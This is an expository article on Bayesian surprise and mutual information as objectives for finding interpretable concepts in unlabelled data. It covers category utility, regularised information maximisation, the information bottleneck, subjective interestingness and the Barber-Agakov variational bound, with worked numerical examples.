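# Bayesian surprise and mutual information as objectives for discovering interpretable concepts in data

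## What surprise and mutual information measure

Bayesian surprise and mutual information measure how much an observer learns from data. Bayesian surprise is how far a single observation moves the observer's beliefs. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Statisticians have used mutual information since the 1950s to compare and design experiments. A program can search unlabelled data for structure by maximising either quantity.

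A concept here is a variable C that a program computes from each data item X to sort the items. If X is a customer review, C might be the answer to "is this a complaint?" or a cluster number from 1 to 20. A program could compute an enormous number of variables from X, and discovering a concept means choosing one that scores well and that a person can interpret. The formulas contain no term for interpretability, so a variable can score highly without matching any human category, meaning a grouping that people use, as shown by their words, judgements or behaviour.

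A generative model, p(x | c), predicts or produces data from a concept. For example, it gives the probability of a particular review, given that the review is a complaint. A discriminative model, p(c | x), infers the concept from the data, such as how likely a review is to be a complaint given its text.

### The five quantities

Entropy is the uncertainty in C before anyone looks at the item:

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

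The entropy of a concept C is the average number of bits needed to learn its value. Quanta Magazine illustrates Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information with a coin that has heads on both sides. Reporting two flips of that coin takes no bits, because the listener already knows the result, while reporting two flips of an ordinary coin takes two. A yes/no concept that is true of half the items in a collection has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is true of one item in a hundred has an entropy of about 0.08 bits.

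Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same values:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(c) log₂ [p(c) / q(c)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ Q) measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q. It is the average under P of the log ratio of P to Q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so D(P ‖ Q) and D(Q ‖ P) usually differ.

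Shannon surprise is a property of one observation:

−log₂ p(x)

Rare observations score high, and that is the whole of its meaning.

Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, that is, of the observer's probabilities after seeing x from those before:

D( p(c | x) ‖ p(c) ) = Σ p(c | x) log₂ [p(c | x) / p(c)]

Observations that change beliefs have high Bayesian surprise. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi used this measure to predict where people look in videos. They proposed measuring it in "wows", where one wow is a doubling of a hypothesis's probability.

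Mutual information is the entropy of C minus the entropy that remains, on average, once the observer has seen X:

I(C; X) = H(C) − H(C | X) = Σ p(c, x) log₂ [p(c, x) / (p(c) p(x))]

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. The right-hand form treats C and X alike, so the quantity is symmetric. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) points out that the two orderings nevertheless have distinct interpretations. For a concept, one ordering measures how well an item reveals its label (the discriminative model's task), and the other measures how much the label narrows down the item (the generative model's). For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums.

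### Television snow

The two kinds of surprise can differ greatly, even though rare events often change people's minds. *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) illustrates this with television "snow", the random black and white dots on a screen with no signal. Any particular frame of snow is extremely improbable, which makes it the most informative thing a television can show by Shannon's measure, even though it is also the most boring.

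Suppose the screen has 100 by 100 pixels and each pixel of snow is black or white at random, so any given frame of snow has probability 2 to the power −10,000. The viewer initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the signal being gone and the rest to a programme being on. No programme would plausibly produce a frame of snow, so after the first one the viewer is practically certain that the signal is gone. The probability they assign to this has grown about a thousandfold, which is about 10 bits of Bayesian surprise. The Shannon surprise of the frame is about 10,010 bits.

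The second frame is a fresh random pattern. Its Shannon surprise is 10,000 bits, barely less than the first frame's. Its Bayesian surprise is practically zero, because it doesn't change the viewer's belief that the screen is showing snow. Only the onset of the snow was worth noticing, and Baldi suggests that it might mean a storm, a toddler or a military coup.

An exact identity lies behind these numbers. Yanagisawa and Honda (2025), in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, write Shannon surprise as a sum of two parts:

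−log₂ p(x) = D( p(c | x) ‖ p(c) ) + U, where U = −Σ p(c | x) log₂ p(x | c)

The first part is Bayesian surprise. The second, U, is the improbability that remains after the observer has learned as much as the data allow about what is producing them. For snow, U is 10,000 bits on every frame, while the 10 bits of learning occur only once.

When every hypothesis fully determines the observation, U is zero and the two measures are equal. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) describes an example from language, in which the Shannon surprise of a word equals the KL divergence between a listener's probabilities over whole utterances before and after the word. U is zero here because a whole utterance already determines which word comes next.

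A program that searches for high Shannon surprise will tend to return noise, because corrupted files and random strings are the least probable items in nearly any collection. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, give the example of a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. Someone who understands the board learns nothing from any throw, even though each one is improbable. Itti and Baldi describe a subtler case, in which an observation is very unlikely under a hypothesis and just as unlikely under its only rival. An outlier detector would flag the observation, but its Bayesian surprise is close to zero because it gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

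### Average surprise is mutual information

Bayesian surprise scores one item, while a concept has to earn its place over a whole collection. The natural step is to average the surprise about C over all the items, weighting each by its probability:

Σ p(x) D( p(c | x) ‖ p(c) )

= Σ p(x) p(c | x) log₂ [p(c | x) / p(c)]

= Σ p(c, x) log₂ [p(c, x) / (p(c) p(x))]

= I(C; X)

The second line writes out the KL divergence. The third replaces p(x) p(c | x) with the joint probability p(c, x) and multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by p(x). The result is the definition of mutual information, so maximising expected Bayesian surprise about C is the same as maximising the mutual information of C and X.

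A small case shows the arithmetic. Half of all reviews are complaints, so the prior is 0.5/0.5. The program looks only at whether a review contains the word "refund", and half of them do. Seeing the word moves the probabilities of complaint and no complaint to 0.9/0.1, and not seeing it moves them to 0.1/0.9. The Bayesian surprise of seeing the word is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits

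By symmetry its absence also carries 0.531 bits, so the average is 0.531. For the mutual information, the entropy of C starts at 1 bit, and the entropy of a 0.9/0.1 belief is 0.469 bits. The difference is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531, the same number. (Each observation turns up half the time and so has a Shannon surprise of 1 bit. Of that bit, 0.531 bears on the concept and 0.469 does not.)

In this example the drop in entropy equals the Bayesian surprise for each observation as well as on average. They match for each observation because the prior is even, and with other priors they can differ. Suppose instead that 90% of reviews are complaints. Four in five reviews are worded so clearly that the reader becomes certain they are complaints, and the fifth is vague and leaves the reader with a 0.5 probability that it is a complaint.

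| | Clear review | Vague review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in entropy (bits) | 0.469 | −0.531 | 0.269 |
| Bayesian surprise (bits) | 0.152 | 0.737 | 0.269 |

The averages match, but the two measures rank the reviews in opposite orders. The vague review changes the reader's mind a good deal but leaves the reader less certain than before, so its drop in entropy is negative. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) shows that, in general, the entropy difference can be positive or negative, KL divergence is never negative, and both average to the mutual information. The choice of measure therefore makes no difference when scoring a concept over a whole collection, but it matters a lot when picking single results to show to a person. Bayesian surprise seems the better choice there, and *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study* (2025) gives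 a good reason why. When the prior and posterior are both normal distributions, the entropy difference depends only on their spreads, so if a new study exposes a bias in earlier work and moves the best estimate a long way, the entropy difference doesn't reflect the shift.

The direction of the divergence also needs checking, because papers differ. Baldi's 2002 paper puts the prior first, D(prior ‖ posterior), as does *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022), which catalogues 18 definitions. Itti and Baldi put the posterior first. Only the posterior-first version averages to mutual information, as Baldi's algebra shows. In the "refund" example, the prior-first version gives 0.737 bits instead of 0.531.

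The asymmetry of the divergence matters for concept discovery, although Baldi wrote that it "does not matter in most cases". A concept often sorts items with certainty. When it does, the posterior gives some value of C a probability of zero, and the prior-first divergence is infinite for every item. Citations are not a reliable guide to the direction either. Wang and colleagues credit the posterior-first formula to the paper in which Baldi used the prior-first one.

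### Surprise depends on the observer

Bayesian surprise depends on the reader's prior, so a review has no Bayesian surprise on its own. Suppose a second reader is 99% sure before reading that a review is a complaint, and agrees with the first that "refund" appears in 90% of complaints and 10% of other reviews. For this reader, seeing the word produces 0.009 bits of surprise, and not seeing it produces 0.153 bits. Mutual information falls from 0.531 bits for the first reader to 0.025 bits for the second, although only their priors differ.

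Surprise also shrinks as an observer learns. Baldi worked through several simple models and found that it falls roughly as one over the number of examples already seen. Wang and colleagues regard this as a defect, because an experienced observer becomes "stubborn". Their example is the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. Observing one such particle would hardly change a physicist's well-supported beliefs about typical lifespans, so its Bayesian surprise would be low even though it was a major discovery.

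The objection is fair, but it depends on which beliefs the calculation tracks. A physicist who also considered the hypothesis "there is a kind of particle we have not met" could have changed their belief in it substantially. Zarcone and colleagues make a similar point with television channels. A viewer who can tell the BBC from CNN learns something when the picture switches between them, but a viewer who understands no English and groups both as "channels I can't follow" learns almost nothing.

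Before optimisation starts, the designer of such a system must choose what the observer believes and what those beliefs are about. Low surprise afterwards does not show that either choice was good. Baldi warned that data can stop being informative for a class of models even if no model in the class is good.

### Lindley's measure

The statistician Dennis Lindley studied average Bayesian surprise well before anyone called it surprise. His paper *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) extended Shannon's theory from messages to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Lindley's measure compares the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs before and after the result. Its average over possible results is the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the data. Experimenters now call that average the expected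 information gain and choose the experiment that maximizes it.

*Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts how José Bernardo justified Lindley's average using decision theory in 1979, which Lindley himself had not done. Suppose the experimenter must announce a probability distribution for the unknown, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The experimenter then does best by reporting honestly, and the expected improvement in reward from running the experiment is exactly Lindley's average. Mutual information is therefore the value of the data to someone who cares only about holding accurate beliefs.

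The unknown can be a concept as well as a physical constant or a model parameter, since *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that an expected information gain exists for almost any quantity of interest. Concept discovery reverses Lindley's problem of choosing which data to collect to answer a fixed question, because the data are fixed and the program chooses the question.

That reversal removes a safeguard, since nobody has decided in advance that the question is worth asking. If C is a fixed function of X, seeing the item leaves no uncertainty about C, so I(C; X) equals H(C). Every yes/no variable that splits the collection in half then scores the maximum of one bit. "Is this a complaint?" does so if half the reviews are complaints, and so does "Does this review have an even number of characters?" if half of them do. Distinguishing between them requires adding something to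 the objective, such as a separate target that C should be informative about, as in the information bottleneck.

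## Choosing what a concept should be informative about

Maximising I(C;X) alone leaves far too many equally good concepts. A collection of 100 items has about 5 × 10²⁸ even two-way splits, and each scores exactly one bit.

Suppose a collection has four equally common kinds of object, described by three yes/no features: a ("has wings"), b ("has feathers") and c ("is male"). Feature a always equals b, and c is independent of both. A program could split the objects by a, by c, or by whether a differs from c, which puts winged females in the same class as wingless males. It could also give each of the four kinds its own class.

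| Score (bits) | Split by a | Split by c | Split by "a differs from c" | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(C;X) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Information summed over single features | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same sum divided by the number of classes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

I(C;X) is the same for every two-way split and higher for the division into all four kinds, because finer classes never carry less information. Summing the information about each feature separately does distinguish the two-way splits. Knowing whether an object has wings also tells us whether it has feathers, so the split by a scores 2 bits. Knowing that an object is in the class "winged female or wingless male" gives no information about any one of wings, feathers or sex, so that split scores zero. The division into four kinds still scores highest, at 3 bits, but dividing each score by the number of classes puts the split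 by a first.

Trained classifiers run into the same problem. In 1991 Bridle, Heading and MacKay, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, trained a network on unlabelled data by maximising

I(C;X) = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

They called this criterion "firm but fair" because it rewards confident predictions (firm) and an even spread of items over the classes (fair). In their illustration, the network divided 30 points from a single round cloud, which contains no groups, into regions with roughly equal numbers of points. They warned that any hard, even split is a global maximum "regardless of whether it chopped the data into natural classes". Ohl, Mattei and colleagues (2022) show in *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* that, with two bell-shaped clusters, a sharp boundary through the clusters scores the same as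 one between them, provided it halves the data.

A designer can break the tie either by requiring the concept to be informative about something more specific than the whole of X, or by limiting which concepts the program considers.

### Each feature separately

Category utility is the score in the bottom row of the table:

CU = (1/K) Σᵢ I(C; Fᵢ)

Here K is the number of categories and F₁, F₂ and so on are the features. Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed the formula above as a measure of how useful a category is for communicating the properties of things. Each category c contributes its probability times the drop in uncertainty about the features, P(c) [H(F) − H(F | c)]. These contributions add up to the mutual information, so dividing by K gives the average contribution per category.

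Another version is based on guessing and replaces the logarithms with squared probabilities. *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) applies it to newspapers. Suppose a third of newspapers are tabloids, 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover, and 60% of all newspapers do. Someone who guesses "picture" as often as pictures occur will correctly guess a picture with probability 0.6² = 0.36, or 0.9² = 0.81 for a known tabloid. The category "tabloid" therefore scores 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36) = 0.15. Black ink adds nothing to the score because all newspapers use it. The two versions nearly always rank categories alike; Gluck and Corter found that they differed mainly when one version broke a tie that the other left. *Incremental Concept Formation over Visual Images Without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) prefers entropies, partly because they extend easily to continuous features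 such as pixel brightness.

Why does summing over features work where I(C;X) fails? The answer involves total correlation, which measures how far the features are from being independent:

TC(X) = Σᵢ H(Fᵢ) − H(X)

In the example the three features have 1 bit of entropy each and 2 bits jointly, so the total correlation is 1 bit, all of it due to b copying a. Write TC(X | C) for the average total correlation that remains within the classes. Then, for any concept,

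Σᵢ I(C; Fᵢ) = I(C;X) + [TC(X) − TC(X | C)]

The term in square brackets is the dependence among features that the concept accounts for. It is 1 bit for the split by a and 0 for the split by c. For "a differs from c" it is −1 bit, because the three features determine one another within each class, so the split adds dependence. Category utility therefore rewards a concept for explaining why features go together, in addition to the mutual information, which is the same for every even split.

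A designer can also maximise the bracketed term alone, as the CorEx system does. This suits a search for hidden common causes, because the effects of a common cause are independent once the cause is known. The typical failure is to miss anything that shows up in only one feature. In the example, a split by sex scores zero, even though sex is a real property of the objects. Naming all four kinds scores 1 bit, the same as the split by a, so the number of classes still needs a limit.

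Category utility is still used, mostly in Cobweb, a program Fisher published in 1987. Cobweb sorts items one at a time down a tree of concepts. At each branch, it adds the item to an existing class, creates a new class, merges two classes or splits one, whichever gives the highest category utility averaged over the resulting classes (*Incremental and Data-Efficient Concept Formation to Support Masked Word Prediction*, 2024).

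Recent papers on Cobweb describe its objective simply as I(C;X). Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan (2026), in *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation*, call category utility "precisely the mutual information" of features and concept, while treating features as independent within each class. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) makes the same assumption to get a formula that a program can evaluate exactly. The assumption also lets the score choose between concepts. By the identity above, if the features really are independent within every class, the sum over features exceeds I(C;X) by TC(X), which is the same for every concept, so both scores give the same ranking. If the features are not independent, the two scores can rank concepts differently. For "a differs from c", the sum over features is 0 and the true mutual information is 1 bit.

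Category utility misses concepts that depend only on a combination of features, some of which matter. For example, a bank clerk needs to know that the two signatures on a cheque differ, but this fact gives no information about either signature alone. Category utility also counts every listed feature separately, so the result depends on the list. If the example had a fourth feature that always equals c, such as "has a Y chromosome", the split by a, the split by c and the naming of all four kinds would tie at 1 bit each. With one more copy of c, the split by c would score highest. Similarly, if a database stores temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, category utility counts temperature twice for no good reason.

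The score also depends on what else is in the collection. "Fruit" scores zero in a collection that contains only fruit. When Corter and Gluck added an imaginary contrasting group that shared no features with fruit, "fruit" scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes".

### The input, with a restricted classifier

Another approach keeps I(C;X) and limits the concepts that the program may use. Bridle and colleagues had noticed that simple networks sometimes gave reasonable results only because they couldn't draw contorted boundaries. Gomes, Krause and Perona, in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (2010), put that restriction into the objective:

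maximise I(C;X) − R(W)

W stands for the classifier's parameters and R is a penalty on complicated boundaries. The basic version uses logistic regression, in which each class's score is a weighted sum of the features, and sets R to λ times the sum of the squared weights. Small weights make predictions change gradually, so an item near a boundary gets an uncertain prediction, which lowers the mutual information. The best place for a boundary is therefore where there are few items.

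The penalty breaks the tie in the four-kinds example. No weighted sum of a, b and c can express "a differs from c", which rules out that split. To split by a, the classifier can divide the weight equally between a and b. It then reaches any given level of confidence with half the sum of squared weights it would need to split by c, so the split by a again scores higher.

On a toy dataset with three clusters, the unpenalised objective fragmented the data. With the penalty, a classifier that started with 50 classes ended up using three, because empty classes incur no penalty. Gomes and colleagues also ran the method on 319,209 recordings of electrical spikes in a rat's brain. It reduced 100 initial classes to 33 in 12 minutes, and the waveforms within the clusters they inspected looked much alike.

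This method is attractive when the features are good and no other information is available. The number of classes isn't really a discovery, though, because it depends on λ, and a larger λ typically leaves fewer classes. A simple boundary also may not fall where a user needs one. On 4,127 chemical compounds labeled for anti-cancer activity, the method beat its rivals, but its agreement with the labels stayed at about 0.06 or less on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

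The preference for equal classes is easier to fix. H(C) equals log K minus the KL divergence of the class sizes from a uniform distribution, and Gomes and colleagues point out that a designer can replace the uniform distribution with any other. This makes sense when the designer expects a few large classes and many rare ones.

"Simple" also depends on the classifier and the features. The question of whether a review has an even number of characters is hopeless for a weighted sum of word counts, but trivial if someone has included the parity of the length as a feature. At the other extreme, a flexible enough classifier brings back the original problem. In Ohl, Mattei and Precioso (2025), *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information*, a model that can assign each item to a class freely, without looking at the item's features, produces an even partition that ignores the three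 obvious clusters in the data. (Anyone who implements the objective from that tutorial should note that its "firm but fair" formula has the signs reversed.)

Much of the later work explicitly takes the distance between items into account. Barber and Agakov (2005) restricted the classifier so that items close to the same point in feature space tend to share a class. Ohl, Mattei and colleagues replaced the KL divergence inside the mutual information with measures that depend on distances between items. The simplest compares the average feature values of the classes. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the distance between the two averages is √2 for the split by a, 1 for the split by c and 0 for "a differs from c". Category utility ranks the three splits in the same order. But someone has to choose the distance, and for images or text that choice can largely determine the result.

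### A second view of the same item

A designer who can't say which features matter may still know that two pieces of data come from the same thing. The program then computes C from one view, X, and maximises its information about the other:

maximise I(C; X′)

In an early form of this idea, Becker and Hinton (1992) trained two networks on different but dependent inputs so that their outputs would share as much information as possible. *Statistical mechanics of mutual information maximization* (Urbanczik, 2000) analyses this method. Schmidhuber and Prelinger (1993) state that the designer needs to know only that both patterns in a pair belong to the same class, not what the classes are, how many there are or which features define them.

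Suppose one view of the four kinds, X, shows a and c, and the other, X′, shows only b. Splitting the kinds by a gives 1 bit of information about X′, while splitting them by c or by whether a differs from c gives none. A concept C that distinguishes all four kinds also gives only 1 bit, because C can't carry more information about X′ than X does. The objective therefore doesn't reward distinctions finer than the split by a.

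This depends entirely on what the second view leaves out. A second view is useful because it scrambles whatever the designer considers irrelevant. If it is an exact copy of the first, it shows a, b and c again, and all three two-way splits return to 1 bit.

Modern systems usually make the second view themselves by cropping, rescaling or rotating an image. In their tutorial, Ohl and colleagues trace this practice to attempts to regularise mutual information. Hu and colleagues (2017) required a classifier to give nearly the same prediction after a small change to the input, and contrastive learning made agreement between an image and its altered copy the objective.

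The method needs no labels and works well when the designer knows which changes shouldn't matter. It goes wrong when the two views share something trivial. Two crops of one photograph can share a watermark or a camera's colour cast, and two halves of a review can share the writer's spelling mistakes. Each of these can add as many bits of mutual information as the subject of the photograph or review. An alteration can also remove a distinction that people need, as when turning handwritten digits upside down makes a 6 into a 9.

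### A target variable

If someone can name what the concept is for, the program can aim at that directly. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, argue that extracting the relevant part of a signal "is not well posed without a suitable definition of relevance". A recording of speech carries information about the words and about the speaker, and nothing in the sound decides which of these a summary should keep. They let a target variable Y decide:

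minimise I(C;X) − β I(C;Y)

The first term charges for every bit that the concept keeps about the input, and the second pays β for every bit about the target. At β = 0 everything falls into one class. As β grows, the classes become arbitrarily detailed. (Some papers put β on the other term, so a large value there means strong compression.)

Suppose the target in the four-kinds example is "can fly", and exactly the winged objects can. Having no concept scores 0, the split by a scores 1 − β and naming all four kinds scores 2 − β. Once β exceeds 1, the split by a has the lowest score and the program adopts it. Naming all four kinds never becomes better, however large β is. If the target is instead "a differs from c", the best split is by whether a and c differ, which category utility scores at zero. *Where is the information in data?* (Murphy and Bassett, 2024) gives a weather example of this,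 in which a town has a storm only when its two neighbours have different weather. "The neighbours differ" is then a very useful concept for predicting storms in that town.

The optimal assignment has a revealing form:

p(c | x) ∝ p(c) exp[ −β D( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | c) ) ]

An item goes to the classes whose distributions over Y are similar to the distribution given that item. The KL divergence acts as the distance between items, and it follows from the objective rather than being chosen by hand. If Y is whether a customer cancels, two reviews with no words in common belong together when they imply the same probability of cancellation.

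An information bottleneck can group inputs that have little in common except what they predict. An angry complaint and a cheerful note from a customer who is moving abroad may both predict a cancellation, so the bottleneck can put them in the same class. That class is useful for forecasting but nearly impossible to name. Murphy and Bassett (2022) describe the general problem in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*. A standard bottleneck compresses the whole input at once, so the concept can be any black-box function of the input, and nobody can see which parts the information came from.

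### Finding which distinctions carry the information

Murphy and Bassett's remedy is to give each feature its own bottleneck:

minimise β Σᵢ I(Uᵢ; Fᵢ) − I(U₁, …, Uₙ; Y)

Uᵢ is a noisy summary of feature Fᵢ alone. A small neural network turns each value of the feature into a bell-shaped distribution, and another network predicts the target from samples of all the summaries. If the distributions for two values overlap completely, the second network can't distinguish them. A penalty with weight β pulls all the distributions towards a common reference, so the model keeps a distinction only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. Training starts with β near zero and raises it until the summaries contain no information, so a single run produces a range of models. A grid for each feature then shows which pairs of values the model still distinguishes.

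One of their examples is a medical test with four equally likely results, A to D. When the treatment depends only on whether the result is A or B, the mutual information between result and treatment is 1 bit. The grid shows what that bit represents by merging A with B and C with D, so the only distinction that matters for treatment is between {A, B} and {C, D}.

They also applied the method to hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. in 2011 and 2012, with twelve features describing the time and the weather. The most valuable bit comes from the hour of the day and roughly separates night, commuting hours and all other hours. One bit can cover three groups because the separation between them may be partial. With four bits, the model also distinguishes the morning commute from the evening one, 2011 from 2012, working days from days off, and temperatures above about 15°C from those below.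 In the 2022 paper, the days of the week fall into weekdays and weekends. The model learned these groupings without being given them, and a person can read them directly from the grid.

The readable groupings don't seem to reduce accuracy. Models that add up the effects of separate features have a typical error of about 100 rentals on this dataset, and Murphy and Bassett's model has a lower error using only 7 bits of information about its inputs.

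Category utility gives duplicate features extra weight, whereas the bottleneck penalizes repeated information. The bicycle data include both temperature and apparent temperature, and apparent temperature contributes almost nothing, presumably because temperature has already supplied the information. A feature missing from the result may therefore still be related to the target.

The method needs features that are meaningful individually, such as hours and temperatures, rather than single pixels. It also doesn't show how the features combine. In the storm example, it finds that both neighbouring towns matter equally, but the concept "the neighbours differ" remains hidden in the prediction network.

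### When the user's beliefs should count

The hour of the day predicts bicycle rentals best, as anyone who has lived in a city would expect. The method is right to report it, but an analyst who has worked on bicycle rentals for ten years wants to learn something new, and none of the objectives so far accounts for what the analyst already knows. Mutual information is an average of Bayesian surprise, with the frequency of each class in the collection as the prior. Bayesian surprise with the user's own prior is the better score when the user is an expert, when a few well-known patterns dominate the data, or when the program will report many findings in a row and should avoid repeating earlier ones.

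Data miners reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s, after their programs had produced long lists of patterns that were strong but obvious. In *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* (2010), De Bie credits Silberschatz and Tuzhilin with introducing subjective interestingness in 1995, which counts a pattern as interesting if it departs from what a particular user believes.

De Bie turned the idea into a score. The user states some beliefs about the data, such as an overall average, and the program finds the maximum-entropy distribution that fits them, meaning the one that assumes as little as possible beyond them. This background distribution gives a probability for any pattern that might turn up. As *Mining Subjectively Interesting Attributed Subgraphs* (2019) explains, the program then weighs the pattern's improbability against the length of its description:

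interestingness = −log₂ P(pattern) / description length

Suppose a manager believes that 10% of reviews mention late delivery and has no other expectations. The program finds that all 12 reviews from Leeds mention it. Under the manager's beliefs, this pattern has a probability of 0.1¹², so it gives the manager about 40 bits of information. A colleague who knows that the Leeds warehouse flooded expects 90% of the reviews from there to mention late delivery, so the same pattern gives the colleague less than 2 bits.

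The numerator is both the Shannon surprise of the pattern and, in this setting, its Bayesian surprise. The user is uncertain about the whole dataset, so learning that the pattern is present rules out every dataset without it. The KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old is then exactly −log₂ P(pattern). Shannon surprise tends to favour noise, and dividing by the description length counters this. A full list of the pixels in a frame of television snow has 10,000 bits of surprise but also takes 10,000 bits to write down, so it scores about 1. A short description of a very improbable pattern scores far higher.

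After showing a pattern, the program adds it to the background distribution. Once the manager has seen the Leeds pattern, its score drops to zero, and so does the score of any pattern it implies, such as "most reviews from Leeds mention late delivery". *A Subjective Interestingness measure for Business Intelligence explorations* (2019) describes the aim as improving the user's beliefs as much as possible while demanding little of the user's attention.

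The drawback is that someone has to supply the beliefs. De Bie considers it as important to formalise them as to compare patterns with them. Users rarely write down everything they know. If the colleague forgets to mention the flood, the program will report the late deliveries in Leeds as a discovery.

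## Alternating between a generative and a discriminative model

A program can compute these scores by counting when there are only four kinds of object and three features. For photographs or robot recordings, the mutual information depends on the probability of each concept given each item, or of each item given each concept, and both are unknown. The usual solution is to train a discriminative model to estimate the first and a generative model to estimate the second, and to use each to improve the other.

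### The Barber-Agakov bound

In *The IM Algorithm* (2003), Barber and Agakov showed that replacing the unknown probability with a model's estimate gives a variational lower bound on the mutual information. The bound has two versions, and the right one depends on where the pairs of concepts and items come from.

Suppose the program picks a concept at random and a generative model produces an item from it. The generative model p(x | c) is then exact, because it is what makes the items. The probability that a given item came from concept c, p(c | x), follows from Bayes' rule, but for a network that draws images the calculation is usually out of reach. A discriminative model q(c | x) can estimate it:

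I(C;X) = H(C) + E[log₂ p(c | x)]

= H(C) + E[log₂ q(c | x)] + E[D( p(c | x) ‖ q(c | x) )]

≥ H(C) + E[log₂ q(c | x)]

Here E is the average over pairs. The first line defines mutual information, and the second substitutes the model's estimate and adds a correction. The correction is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound. As *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) points out, this KL divergence is exactly the gap between the bound and the true mutual information.

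Now suppose that the items are real data and the discriminative model sorts them. This time q(c | x) is exact, because it decides which concept each item gets. The unknown is the distribution of items within each class, q(x | c), and a generative model p(x | c) estimates it:

I(C;X) = H(X) + E[log₂ q(x | c)] ≥ H(X) + E[log₂ p(x | c)]

The gap is the average KL divergence of the real contents of a class from the generative model's version of them. For images nobody knows H(X), but it depends only on the data, so the program can ignore it and maximise the other term. Barber and Agakov derived this second version. (Their paper uses the letter q for the generative side.)

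In the "refund" example, the concept "complaint" has 1 bit of entropy, the word "refund" raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. A discriminative model that estimates the probability as 0.8 when the word is present and 0.2 when it is absent, instead of 0.9 and 0.1, gives a bound of 0.478 bits. An overconfident model that estimates 0.99 and 0.01 gives 0.323 bits. With estimates of 0.9999 and 0.0001, the bound is −0.33 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. Barber and Agakov also got a few negative values and left them out of one of their graphs.

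A low bound can therefore mean either that the concept is uninformative or that the model is bad. A high bound is better evidence if the program computes it on items it didn't train on. Even then, such estimates have limits when the true information is large.

Many familiar training methods maximise this bound. If the generative model is a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted item, then maximising E[log₂ p(x | c)] is the same as minimising the expected squared prediction error. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an item and then reconstructs it, is one example. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to a system in which several agents learn to cooperate. A decoder has to reconstruct each agent's observations from that agent's concepts, which keeps the concepts informative about the observations. The concept can also be a passage of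 text, as in natural language autoencoders.

### Six items by hand

Barber and Agakov's algorithm maximises the bound by coordinate ascent. It alternates between improving the sorting with the generative model held fixed and improving the generative model with the sorting held fixed. Neither step can lower the bound, because both steps optimise the same objective.

Take six items with three yes/no features each:

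111, 110, 111, 001, 000, 001

Suppose six items, numbered 1 to 6, start in two poorly chosen groups, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. A simple generative model describes each group by how often each feature occurs and treats the features as independent within the group.

The first group contains 111, 110 and 001, so each feature has a frequency of 2/3. The second contains 111, 000 and 001, so the frequencies are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The two groups hardly differ, since each of the first two features gives 0.08 bits of information about the group and the third gives none, for a total of 0.16 bits.

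Next, each item goes to the group in which it is more probable. Item 3 is 111. Its probability is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27 in the first group and 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27 in the second, so it moves to the first. Item 4 is 001. Its probability is 2/27 in the first group and 8/27 in the second, so it moves to the second. The other four items stay where they are.

The groups are now {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The program refits the frequencies, which are 1, 1 and 2/3 in the first group and 0, 0 and 2/3 in the second. Each of the first two features now determines the group, so the information summed over features is 2 bits. Another round leaves the groups and frequencies unchanged.

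| | E[log₂ p(x \| c)] | Bound on I(C;X), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting groups, frequencies fitted | −2.755 | −0.837 |
| Items 3 and 4 moved | −2.088 | −0.170 |
| Frequencies refitted | −0.918 | 1.000 |

Neither step can lower the bound. Moving an item to the group that makes it likelier raises that item's term in the average and leaves the others unchanged. Refitting sets each group's frequencies to the observed ones, which make its members more likely than any other frequencies would. There are only 64 ways to put six items into two labelled groups, so the process must eventually stop.

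The true mutual information between the groups and the feature patterns also rose, from 0.33 bits to 1 bit, because the starting groups had separated identical items (1 and 3 are both 111, and 4 and 6 are both 001). The bound rose much more, because the simple generative model described the starting groups badly, which made the bound far too low, but described the final groups perfectly, which made the bound equal to the true mutual information. The search found sensible groups because the generative model was too simple to describe arbitrary groups well. With a generative model that could memorise the members of each group, the search would stop at the starting groups, with a score of 0.33 bits, because every item would already be at least as likely in its own group as in the other.

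The alternation also increases the information summed over features, which is the score that category utility divides by the number of categories. This is because, with freshly fitted frequencies, the sum equals the bound plus the total correlation of the data, which is 1 bit here and doesn't depend on the groups.

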